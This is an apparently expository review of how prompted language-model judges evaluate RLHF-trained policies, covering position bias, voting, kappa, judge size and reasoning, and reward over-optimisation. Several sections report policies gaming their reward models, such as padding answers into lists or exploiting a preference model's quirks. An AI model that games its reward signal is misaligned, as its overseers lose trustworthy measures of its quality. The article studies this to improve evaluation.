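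The judge was an instruction-tuned, medium-sized PaLM 2. For each test prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled one response from the trained policy and one from the fine-tuned model it started from, labelled them A and B, and asked the judge which was more helpful. They instructed the judge to write a one-sentence comparison first and then, on a new line, only the letter of the better response. Because a language model writes one token at a time, the letter can depend on the comparison. For harmlessness, they replaced "helpful" with "harmless" in the judge's prompt. The prompt defines neither word and contains no example of a good verdict.

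Judges often have a position bias, meaning they favor the response shown in a particular position. Wang and colleagues therefore presented each pair in both orders, collected eight verdicts per order, and declared the response with more votes the winner. Suppose a judge picks the better response 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. The better response then gets, on average, 7.2 votes in one order and 4.8 in the other, or 12 out of 16. If the judge always picks the first response, the votes split 8 to 8, so the bias produces a tie rather than a false win.

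Voting also reduces the effect of random variation between verdicts. If a response gets 60 percent of single verdicts and the verdicts are independent, it wins a vote of sixteen about 72 percent of the time, ties 14 percent of the time and loses 14 percent. The result is more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. If the judge gives 60 percent of its verdicts to the worse response because it is longer, voting makes that mistake more frequent.

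A win rate based on votes also measures something different from one based on single verdicts. A policy that gets 60 percent of the verdicts on every prompt would have a win rate of 79 percent after voting, counting ties as half a win. Readers therefore need to know how each study turned verdicts into wins before they can compare win rates across studies.

### A reward that levels off

The change that Wang and colleagues were testing replaces the reward r with

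u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response that is already good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Its logarithm rises almost in a straight line while the response is much worse than the reference, and flattens out near zero once the response is much better. Take again the two responses that beat the reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. With β = 1, the raw score makes the second one ten times as likely relative to the first, while u makes it only 1.01 times as likely. The policy gains more by improving its poor responses than by raising scores that are already high.

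For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores.

The transformation also helps when a policy has two goals. Suppose one response beats the references 90 percent of the time on helpfulness and 90 percent on harmlessness, while another beats them 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 99 percent on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. With β = 1, this multiplies the balanced response's likelihood relative to the other's by 1.8. The product is the probability of being good in both respects only if the two judgments are independent.

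The PaLM 2 judge and T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, both evaluated the policies trained for a single goal. In both evaluations, policies trained with the transformed reward had higher win rates at every distance from the starting model.

The levels of the two win rates can't be compared, because the judge and T5-XXL counted wins differently. The judge compared the policy's response with one random response from the starting model, so an unimproved policy would win half the time. T5-XXL counted a win only if the response scored above the starting model's 85th percentile for helpfulness or its 95th for harmlessness, so an unimproved policy would win about 15 percent of the time on helpfulness and 5 percent on harmlessness. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether T5-XXL overrated the policies, as Eisenstein and colleagues found in their experiment.

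Wang and colleagues do not report checking the judge against human judgments, but they did count two shortcuts. Policies trained on the raw reward more often answered in lists and told users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The transformed reward substantially reduced both habits. Because these counts don't depend on either evaluator, they make it more credible that the transformation reduced reward hacking. The results for policies trained on both goals at once are less certain, because only T5-XXL evaluated them.

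### Separate from the training

The PaLM 2 judge differed from the training reward model in three relevant ways. The policies had not been trained against it, it had not learned from the preference data, and it was larger. A judge can have one of these properties without the others.

| Examiner | Separate from training | Zero-shot | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model used in training | No | No | No |
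| A reward model of the same size, trained on the same data with a new seed | Yes | No | No |
| A larger reward model trained on the same data, such as T5-XXL | Yes | No | Yes |
| A larger prompted model, such as PaLM 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using a judge separate from the training reward model protects against errors specific to that reward model. The clearest evidence comes from judges with no other advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues found that when the training reward model selected responses, reward models that differed from it only in their random seeds gave those responses smaller gains.

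*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) provides a second case with a prompted judge. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses together as input and outputs the probability that people prefer one to the other. A policy trains by competing with another policy, and the preference model's output determines which one wins. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

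The preference model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Munos and colleagues used it to train twelve policies that differed mainly in their choice of opponent. They also trained an ordinary RLHF policy against a reward model. To compare the policies, they told PaLM 2 Large that it was an expert summary rater and had it output 1 or 2 to indicate the better of two summaries. They used 2,000 samples for each pair of policies.

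| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF policy, by the training preference model | The same, by PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| A mixture, mostly the policy itself | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| An equal mixture of the policy and the starting model | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| The starting model | 16.7% | 14.8% |

All twelve policies had lower win rates against the RLHF policy when PaLM 2 Large judged the comparisons than when the preference model did, by an average of 15 percentage points. This would be expected if the policies had learned to exploit the preference model, because the RLHF policy was trained against a different model. The self-play policy beat the RLHF policy in three of four comparisons under the preference model, but there was no clear difference between them when PaLM 2 Large judged. The same policy still ranked first under both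 evaluators, the one whose opponent during training was mostly itself.

Part of the gap may instead arise because the preference model's figures include a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, which can favour one policy over another regardless of the quality of their summaries. Munos and colleagues also don't mention swapping the order of the summaries, so position bias could have shifted a result as close to half as 48.9 percent. Because PaLM 2 Large was also larger and zero-shot, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation.

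A prompted judge's verdict on a policy is not independent if the judge helped train that policy. Gehrmann (2025) notes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that automatic evaluators commonly generate the training data for reward models, and that Google describes prompted scoring against rubrics as an important part of training Gemini 2.5. A judge used in either way influences what the policy learns.

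### Zero-shot: instructions in place of preference data

A zero-shot judge has not learned the quirks of the preference data, such as a slight excess of votes for longer answers. The main evidence that this helps is Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of PaLM 2-Large with T5-XXL, which did not isolate the effect of the data. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune one copy of a judge on the preference data, leave another unchanged, and have both evaluate the same over-optimised policies. The Eisenstein, Wang and Munos teams did not run this test.

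The disadvantage of a zero-shot judge is that it must work out what people want from a short prompt, so the wording can matter a lot. In an early check of GPT-4, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, compared the model's verdicts on Reddit summaries with those of human volunteers. One prompt asked only which summary better covered the post's important points. A second also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 had tended to prefer longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

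The PPO policy's best summaries were compared separately with those from a DPO policy, a model with supervised fine-tuning only, and the same PPO policy sampled at a high temperature, which makes its text more random and usually worse.

| | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
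| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4's agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4's agreement with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People's agreement with one another | 65% | not measured | 87% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged DPO worse than PPO, while people judged it better. Asking about conciseness reversed GPT-4's result and brought DPO's win rate within 4 points of the human one. But all six of GPT-4's win rates were lower than those from human judges, so the longer prompt didn't remove the difference completely.

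The agreement figures would not have revealed the problem, because they don't measure whether a judge's errors favour one side, and the win rate depends on that. On the DPO comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often under the simple prompt, which gave the less accurate win rate. If the figures all cover the same comparisons, GPT-4 with the simple prompt disagreed with people on 30 pairs in every 100. It rejected a DPO summary that people preferred in about 20.5 of these and made the opposite mistake in 9.5. With the concise prompt, it disagreed on 33, split 18.5 to 14.5, so more of the errors cancelled out.

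In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) describe a more basic failure, in which a zero-shot judge gave very low scores even to genuine Wikipedia articles and film reviews. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model that answered yes-or-no questions about one text at a time, for example whether a person had written it. Rita and colleagues used it to evaluate 7-billion-parameter Llama models they had trained to continue Wikipedia articles and write positive film reviews. The judge's scores became much more plausible when they added one human-written text to the prompt as an example.

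With the example, the judge could recognise a badly degraded policy. On the film reviews, training without a KL penalty raised the average reward to 2.96, compared with 2.01 for human reviews. The judge's score for how human the text seemed fell to 0.09, compared with 0.73 for human reviews. Rita and colleagues still considered such scores highly dependent on the prompt and mainly useful for finding extreme failures. They don't report the original zero-shot scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

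Comparing two responses avoids part of this problem. A judge that is too strict with every text can still pick the better response, because it is equally strict with both. Comparison doesn't help if the judge's standard wrongly favours one response, as GPT-4's bias toward longer summaries did. Adding an example is a reasonable remedy for a judge that misinterprets the task, but the judge is then no longer strictly zero-shot, and it may start rewarding responses that resemble the example.

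### Larger, and able to check more

A larger model encodes more facts and can solve more problems, so it should be better at recognising errors in well-written answers. In support of this, Eisenstein and colleagues' T5-XXL evaluator detected the collapse of policies trained against much smaller reward models. But this is evidence about the size of a trained evaluator, and their experiments with PaLM 2-Large did not compare it with a smaller prompted judge.

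Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested prompted judges of different sizes, though on ordinary responses. They used 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. With the same prompt, GPT-4o agreed with 67.7 percent of the votes and the smaller GPT-4o mini with 66.5 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 65.7 percent and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash with 63.0 percent.

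The wording of the prompt sometimes mattered more than the size of the model. When Frick and colleagues replaced the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt with AlpacaEval's, GPT-4o mini's agreement fell from 66.5 to 62.8 percent, while GPT-4o's fell only from 67.7 to 67.1 percent. Gehrmann cites two studies in which making a judge's prompt more detailed had little effect. The findings may be compatible, since naming one neglected criterion can help a lot even if a longer description of criteria that the judge already applies adds little.

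### If a trained reward model is just as accurate

Frick and colleagues' results largely support the claim behind an obvious objection to prompted judges, that a good trained reward model can predict people's choices equally well at a much lower cost. Besides comparing evaluators with human votes, they tested whether evaluators could pick the correct answer from pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The table shows their results, with all the judges using the Arena-Hard prompt.

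| Evaluator | Type | Agreement with human votes | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 67.3% | 68% |
| Athene-RM-70B | Trained | 66.6% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompted | 66.5% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-8B | Trained | 64.6% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompted | 64.3% | 63% |
| Baseline that favours longer answers | Fixed rule | 59.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Trained | 59.3% | 61% |

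Athene-RM-70B, the best of the trained reward models, was about as accurate overall as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was more accurate on mathematics problems (86 percent against 79) but less accurate on code (54 percent against 68). Size alone does not ensure agreement with people, since Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, agreed with them less often than a rule that favours longer answers.

More recent prompted judges still do not always beat trained models. Gehrmann asked several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether article summaries contained only information supported by the article. Their verdicts had a correlation of at most 0.50 with human verdicts, while an older model trained on human verdicts from the same dataset reached 0.59. On difficult pairs of translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi, a trained metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters,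 chose the better translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on translations from Chinese into English, at 77 percent compared with 59 percent for CometKiwi. Gehrmann also cites a study in which prompted judges beat dedicated metrics in a similar setup.

The objection is right about accuracy, but an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary responses can still make the same errors as the training reward. A trained evaluator may agree with labelers more often partly because it has learned their quirks. Gehrmann lists oddities in the human annotations among the potential reasons for the summary result.

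Frick and colleagues showed that accuracy is valuable in a reward model used for training. They labelled data with nine reward models, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the trained models. Reward-model accuracy on earlier human votes was the best predictor of how the trained models ranked, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. The study did not test which evaluators best detect over-optimisation.

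A trained reward model could still serve as the examiner. One built on a different language model and trained on different people's preferences would be independent of the original training and could share few errors with the original reward. It might be a better choice than a prompted judge that, like the original reward, favors longer answers. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, GPT-4o matched their choice only 52.7 percent of the time, while Nemotron, one of the least accurate evaluators overall, matched it 62.7 percent.

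### One problem studied by two fields

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics, including prompted judges, address the same problem. Both estimate how good people would think a generated text is, and both can overrate a text because it is long or sounds confident. Yet the researchers who develop them seldom read each other's work. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10 percent of citations crossed from one field to the other. For example, the translation benchmark's developers concluded that hard translations called for more sophisticated methods without having tried existing translation metrics such as CometKiwi.

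Gehrmann still recommends that the fields share their methods without merging or replacing one kind of model with the other, even though a judge that is just another reward model may seem to have no special authority. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A judge's authority then comes partly from its role, and it loses some of that authority if developers start training against it.

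### Which judges researchers use

Researchers have changed judges as new commercial models were released. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were common judges in 2023. Frick and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 in 2024, and Gehrmann used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. All of these models now have stronger successors, so the accuracy figures above may understate what current judges can do, although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did little better than older models at checking summaries.

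Researchers don't always choose the strongest judge available. Fu and Xue (2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and inexpensive model, to make their comparisons. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models, so "larger" often means only that the judge does better on general benchmarks.

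## How often do judges agree with people and with correct answers?

Researchers often justify using a prompted judge by saying that a strong one agrees with people more than 80 percent of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported this figure for GPT-4 in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on topics from writing and role play to mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues had six models answer them, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes, each picking the better of two answers or calling a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and otherwise the result was a tie.

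The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a person, and how often two people agreed, on answers to the opening questions.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% |

GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But that figure leaves out 36 percent of the comparisons, including those where GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was switched. Agreement was close to 100 percent when one of the two models being compared was far better, and about 70 percent when they were closely matched. A developer comparing consecutive versions of a policy should expect agreement nearer 70 percent.

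Later data on ordinary users' votes fit this. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 and the human voters picked the same winner 2,298 times and opposite winners 1,102 times, a 68 percent agreement rate. Frick and colleagues had found almost the same rate for GPT-4o.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including leading models released up to March 2026. The verdicts covered 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 2,981 pairs from RewardBench and 350 pairs from JudgeBench.

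JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024) built it from difficult existing datasets, so each pair of answers is labelled by objective correctness rather than taste. *GRP* (2025) lists 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that reward models scored between 59 and 64 percent.

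The next table shows nine of the 21 judges. Kappa measures agreement after a correction for chance.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
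| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.45 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 86.8% | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 69.6% | 0.37 |

Across all 21 judges, agreement with people's preferences on MT-Bench ranged from 79 to 85 percent, with kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Accuracy in picking the correct answer on JudgeBench ranged from 65 to 96 percent, with kappa from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge's agreement with people was a poor guide to whether it could spot a wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. On RewardBench, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks.

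These figures probably understate what some of the judges can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off or tightly limited reasoning in most models that normally reason before they answer. They did this to keep the comparison even.

### What kappa corrects for

Two raters who guess at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

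Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, multiply the shares of the time that the two raters use each label, then add up the results. If both raters choose A half the time and B half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement of 85 percent then gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

That is well above the 0.38 to 0.51 that Norman and colleagues report for MT-Bench. Their main finding is that raw agreement there exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points, which they attribute to chance agreement. They write that with three balanced labels and a chance rate of about one third, 80 to 85 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa near 0.48, but the formula for kappa gives 0.70 to 0.78.

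The discrepancy between raw agreement and kappa seems to come from ties. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on comparisons where people chose a winner, but they calculate kappa with all three MT-Bench labels (A, B and tie).

Suppose people judge 1,000 pairs and call 200 of them ties. A judge that never declares a tie picks the human choice in 680 of the other 800, so its agreement is 85 percent without ties and 68 percent over all 1,000 pairs. If the judge and the people each choose A and B equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.47. This kappa falls in the reported range because the judge never declares a tie. Real judges can come close to that, as GPT-4.1 did in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, where it declared ties on only 4.25 percent of queries.

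The other two benchmarks support this explanation. With two balanced labels, kappa equals 2p_o − 1, so the gap between agreement (p_o) and kappa is 1 − p_o, the error rate. The judges' average error rate was 21 percent on JudgeBench and 9 percent on RewardBench, and the average gaps were 24 and 10 points. On MT-Bench, however, the error rate was 17 percent and the gap was 38.6 points, so correcting for chance accounts for less than half of the gap.

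Norman and colleagues are still right to recommend reporting kappa, since 66 percent accuracy on JudgeBench sounds much better than a kappa of 0.28. But their MT-Bench result mainly reflects judges picking winners where people see ties, so it is not evidence that judges mostly guess. The 66 percent agreement reported by Zheng and colleagues also suggests that judges do not mostly guess, since it gives a kappa of 0.49 with three equally common labels.

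Unrecognised ties matter less for a win rate than for kappa. If a judge splits the tied pairs evenly between the policy and the baseline, the win rate is on average the same as if each tie counted as half a win. But the win rate is biased if the judge tends to choose the longer response in those pairs.

### Repeatability, position and length

Norman and colleagues had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two sets of verdicts and equals 1 when they all match. The average was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

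They also measured position bias by showing each MT-Bench pair in both orders. Position bias is the distance between 50 percent and the share of verdicts that favoured answer A, and the flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
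| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts and the strongest position bias, favouring one position about 69 percent of the time. A judge can have both, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. High repeatability is also unsurprising because the judges ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable next token.

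Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its overall position bias is low. MiniMax M2.7 showed little overall bias towards either position, yet 18 percent of its verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. Some of those flips may be random variation, since it was also the least repeatable judge.

Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's verdict. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, and they conclude that verbosity bias has become small under standard prompts for comparing two answers. This evidence is weak, because a correlation can't separate length from quality. If people had good reason to prefer the shorter answer in some pairs, a judge could get many of those wrong and still show no overall correlation. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.003, yet Frick and colleagues found that when people preferred the shorter answer, GPT-4o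 agreed with them barely half the time. The effect of length is also larger in tests that add harmless padding to a response.

### Good agreement overall, poor choices on each prompt

Researchers also use judges to pick the best of several responses to a prompt, and overall agreement can be a poor measure of how well they do this. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four responses from Llama models, and compared GPT-5's scores for every response, from 0 to 100, with reference scores that came with the data.

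Across all the responses, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47. But when GPT-5's scores decided which of the four responses to keep, they picked the best one only 31.6 percent of the time, while a random pick would succeed 25 percent of the time. Landesberg also calculated

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks),

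using the average reference score as quality. Recovery was 21 percent, so choosing with GPT-5 captured about a fifth of the possible gain.

The explanation is that some prompts get better responses than others, whichever model answers. A judge can notice this and earn a good overall correlation without being able to rank the responses to any one prompt. In these data, 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores, and 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's, lay between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. From these figures, the overall correlation divides into

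√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06 from differences within prompts,

and about 0.41 from differences between prompts. Only the 0.06 helps to choose a response.

Coarse scoring made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67 percent of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and its expected quality is 0.74.

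Asking the judge to compare responses directly instead of scoring them separately can help. On 7,000 matched pairs, GPT-5's separate scores tied 60 percent of the time and its recovery was 21 percent. Direct comparison reduced ties to 4 percent and raised recovery to 61 percent, though 500 very easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. On a stricter test with four responses, recovery fell when the judge compared every pair, from 26 to 12 percent with GPT-4.1-mini and from 80 to 69 percent with GPT-5. These trials covered only 100 and 40 prompts, respectively.

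Landesberg repeated the scoring experiment with five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, but the size of the drop varied greatly. General ability doesn't explain the judges' ranking, since GPT-4.1-mini recovered twice as much as GPT-5 had on the full set. The reference scores are only proxies for quality, so a judge whose biases happen to match those in the scores would look better than it is.

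Easy comparisons can hide how poorly a judge separates similar responses. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67 percent, although it was no better at separating the four similar responses. Developers who want to use a judge for best-of-n should therefore test it on responses as similar as the ones it will have to choose between. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be an appropriate measure for ranking whole models across many prompts.

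### Does a larger judge do better?

Small judges can be highly consistent and still agree poorly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two models small enough to run on a personal computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3 percent. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human ratings, and were too high by 23 and 10 points out of 100. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, higher than either did with people, so their agreement would have been misleading evidence of accuracy.

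Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain these low correlations, because the raters agreed closely (an average correlation of 0.97). But all the responses came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than the policies developers train today. The judges might do better or worse on fluent text.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 46 percent with the smallest judge to 62 percent with the 4-billion-parameter judge and 68 percent with the largest. From the smallest judge to the largest, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 percent on votes from Chatbot Arena but hardly changed on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, where it went from 78 to 77 percent.

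Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced statistically reliable gains, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. However, Yang and colleagues tested each step separately, so they could have missed a slow improvement spread over several steps. Factors other than size also matter. GLM-5.1, a model from another developer, reached 90 percent on LLMBar. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest kappa on JudgeBench, below the much smaller but newer Qwen 3 8B.

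A judge's size may matter more when the material is demanding. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites a comparison with human exam graders in which only the largest judges agreed reasonably well with the humans, and even they tended to mark leniently.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A judge can be misled by the answer it is checking, even on problems it can solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to ten mathematics questions, in two orders each, and it accepted them in 14 of 20 trials. When they told it to solve each problem before grading, it accepted them in 6 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, it accepted them in 3.

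Newer models can reason at length before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 judges on RewardBench with this reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter judge.

| RewardBench category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Harder chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
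| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points and less than doubled the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computation as the plain prompt. Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to order, raising the share of pairs with consistent verdicts from 83 to 91 percent. On safety, though, a detailed rubric worked better than reasoning and brought accuracy to 95.3 percent. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50 percent on harder chat and safety even with reasoning, so some minimum ability seems necessary.

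The benefit of reasoning depends on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the same family of judges, up to 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. The largest gains were in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check individual steps. Gains on knowledge and safety were small and sometimes negative, and some judges' reasoning led them to consider irrelevant things. Landesberg similarly found that asking the judge to think step by step on open-ended prompts lowered its accuracy from 39 to 35 percent. That test used only 300 prompts, so the drop may be noise.

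More reasoning doesn't always help a judge that already reasons. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at two reasoning settings. The higher setting used about four times as much reasoning and raised the cost from $7 to $29, but agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84 percent. GPT-OSS-120B did improve, from 72 percent at its lowest setting to 84 percent at its highest.

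### The limit set by human disagreement

No judge can match everyone's preferences, because people disagree among themselves. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. A judge can exceed the agreement between two people by always picking the majority's choice, which avoids the noise in individual votes.

The two-person figure still sets bounds on what such a judge could achieve. If people vote independently and 89.4 percent of them prefer the same answer on every pair, two people agree 0.894² + 0.106² = 81 percent of the time, and the ideal judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 89 percent of the time. If people are instead unanimous on 62 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 81 percent of the time, but the ideal judge also agrees with a randomly chosen person only 81 percent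 of the time. The judge's limit lies between 81 and 89 percent, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. GPT-4 may already have reached that limit in 2023, though its figure and the human one cover slightly different sets of comparisons.

Results from newer models also suggest that MT-Bench can hardly distinguish between good judges, though it can still identify poor ones. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 67 to 75 to 81 percent, while agreement on MT-Bench stayed between 83 and 84 percent.

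How well people agree with each other varies by dataset. On PandaLM, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 between people and 0.75 for the best judge, so judges still have room to improve. On 200 technical questions with answers graded on three levels, the kappa between people was only 0.56, and the best judge reached 0.62. A developer who sees a kappa of 0.6 needs to know how well people agree on the same data before deciding whether the judge is good enough.

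Some human votes are also mistakes. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People considered it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. GPT-4 may have pointed out something they had missed, but people can also abandon a correct choice after reading a fluent explanation, and the experiment did not distinguish between these possibilities.

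## Do judges make the same mistakes as reward models?

Prompted judges make some of the same mistakes as reward models, and which mistakes they share matters more than how many they make in total. In the simple model of shared error, a judge can rate a decline in quality as an improvement only if it is biased towards features that training increased.

Position bias is common but mostly harmless in this respect. A policy can't learn to appear first, and showing each pair in both orders turns most of the bias into ties. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Each pair appeared in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded positions, order decided between 8 and 84 percent of the items, with a median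 of 40 percent. If order decides 40 percent of pairs and a policy wins 70 percent of the rest, its measured win rate is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

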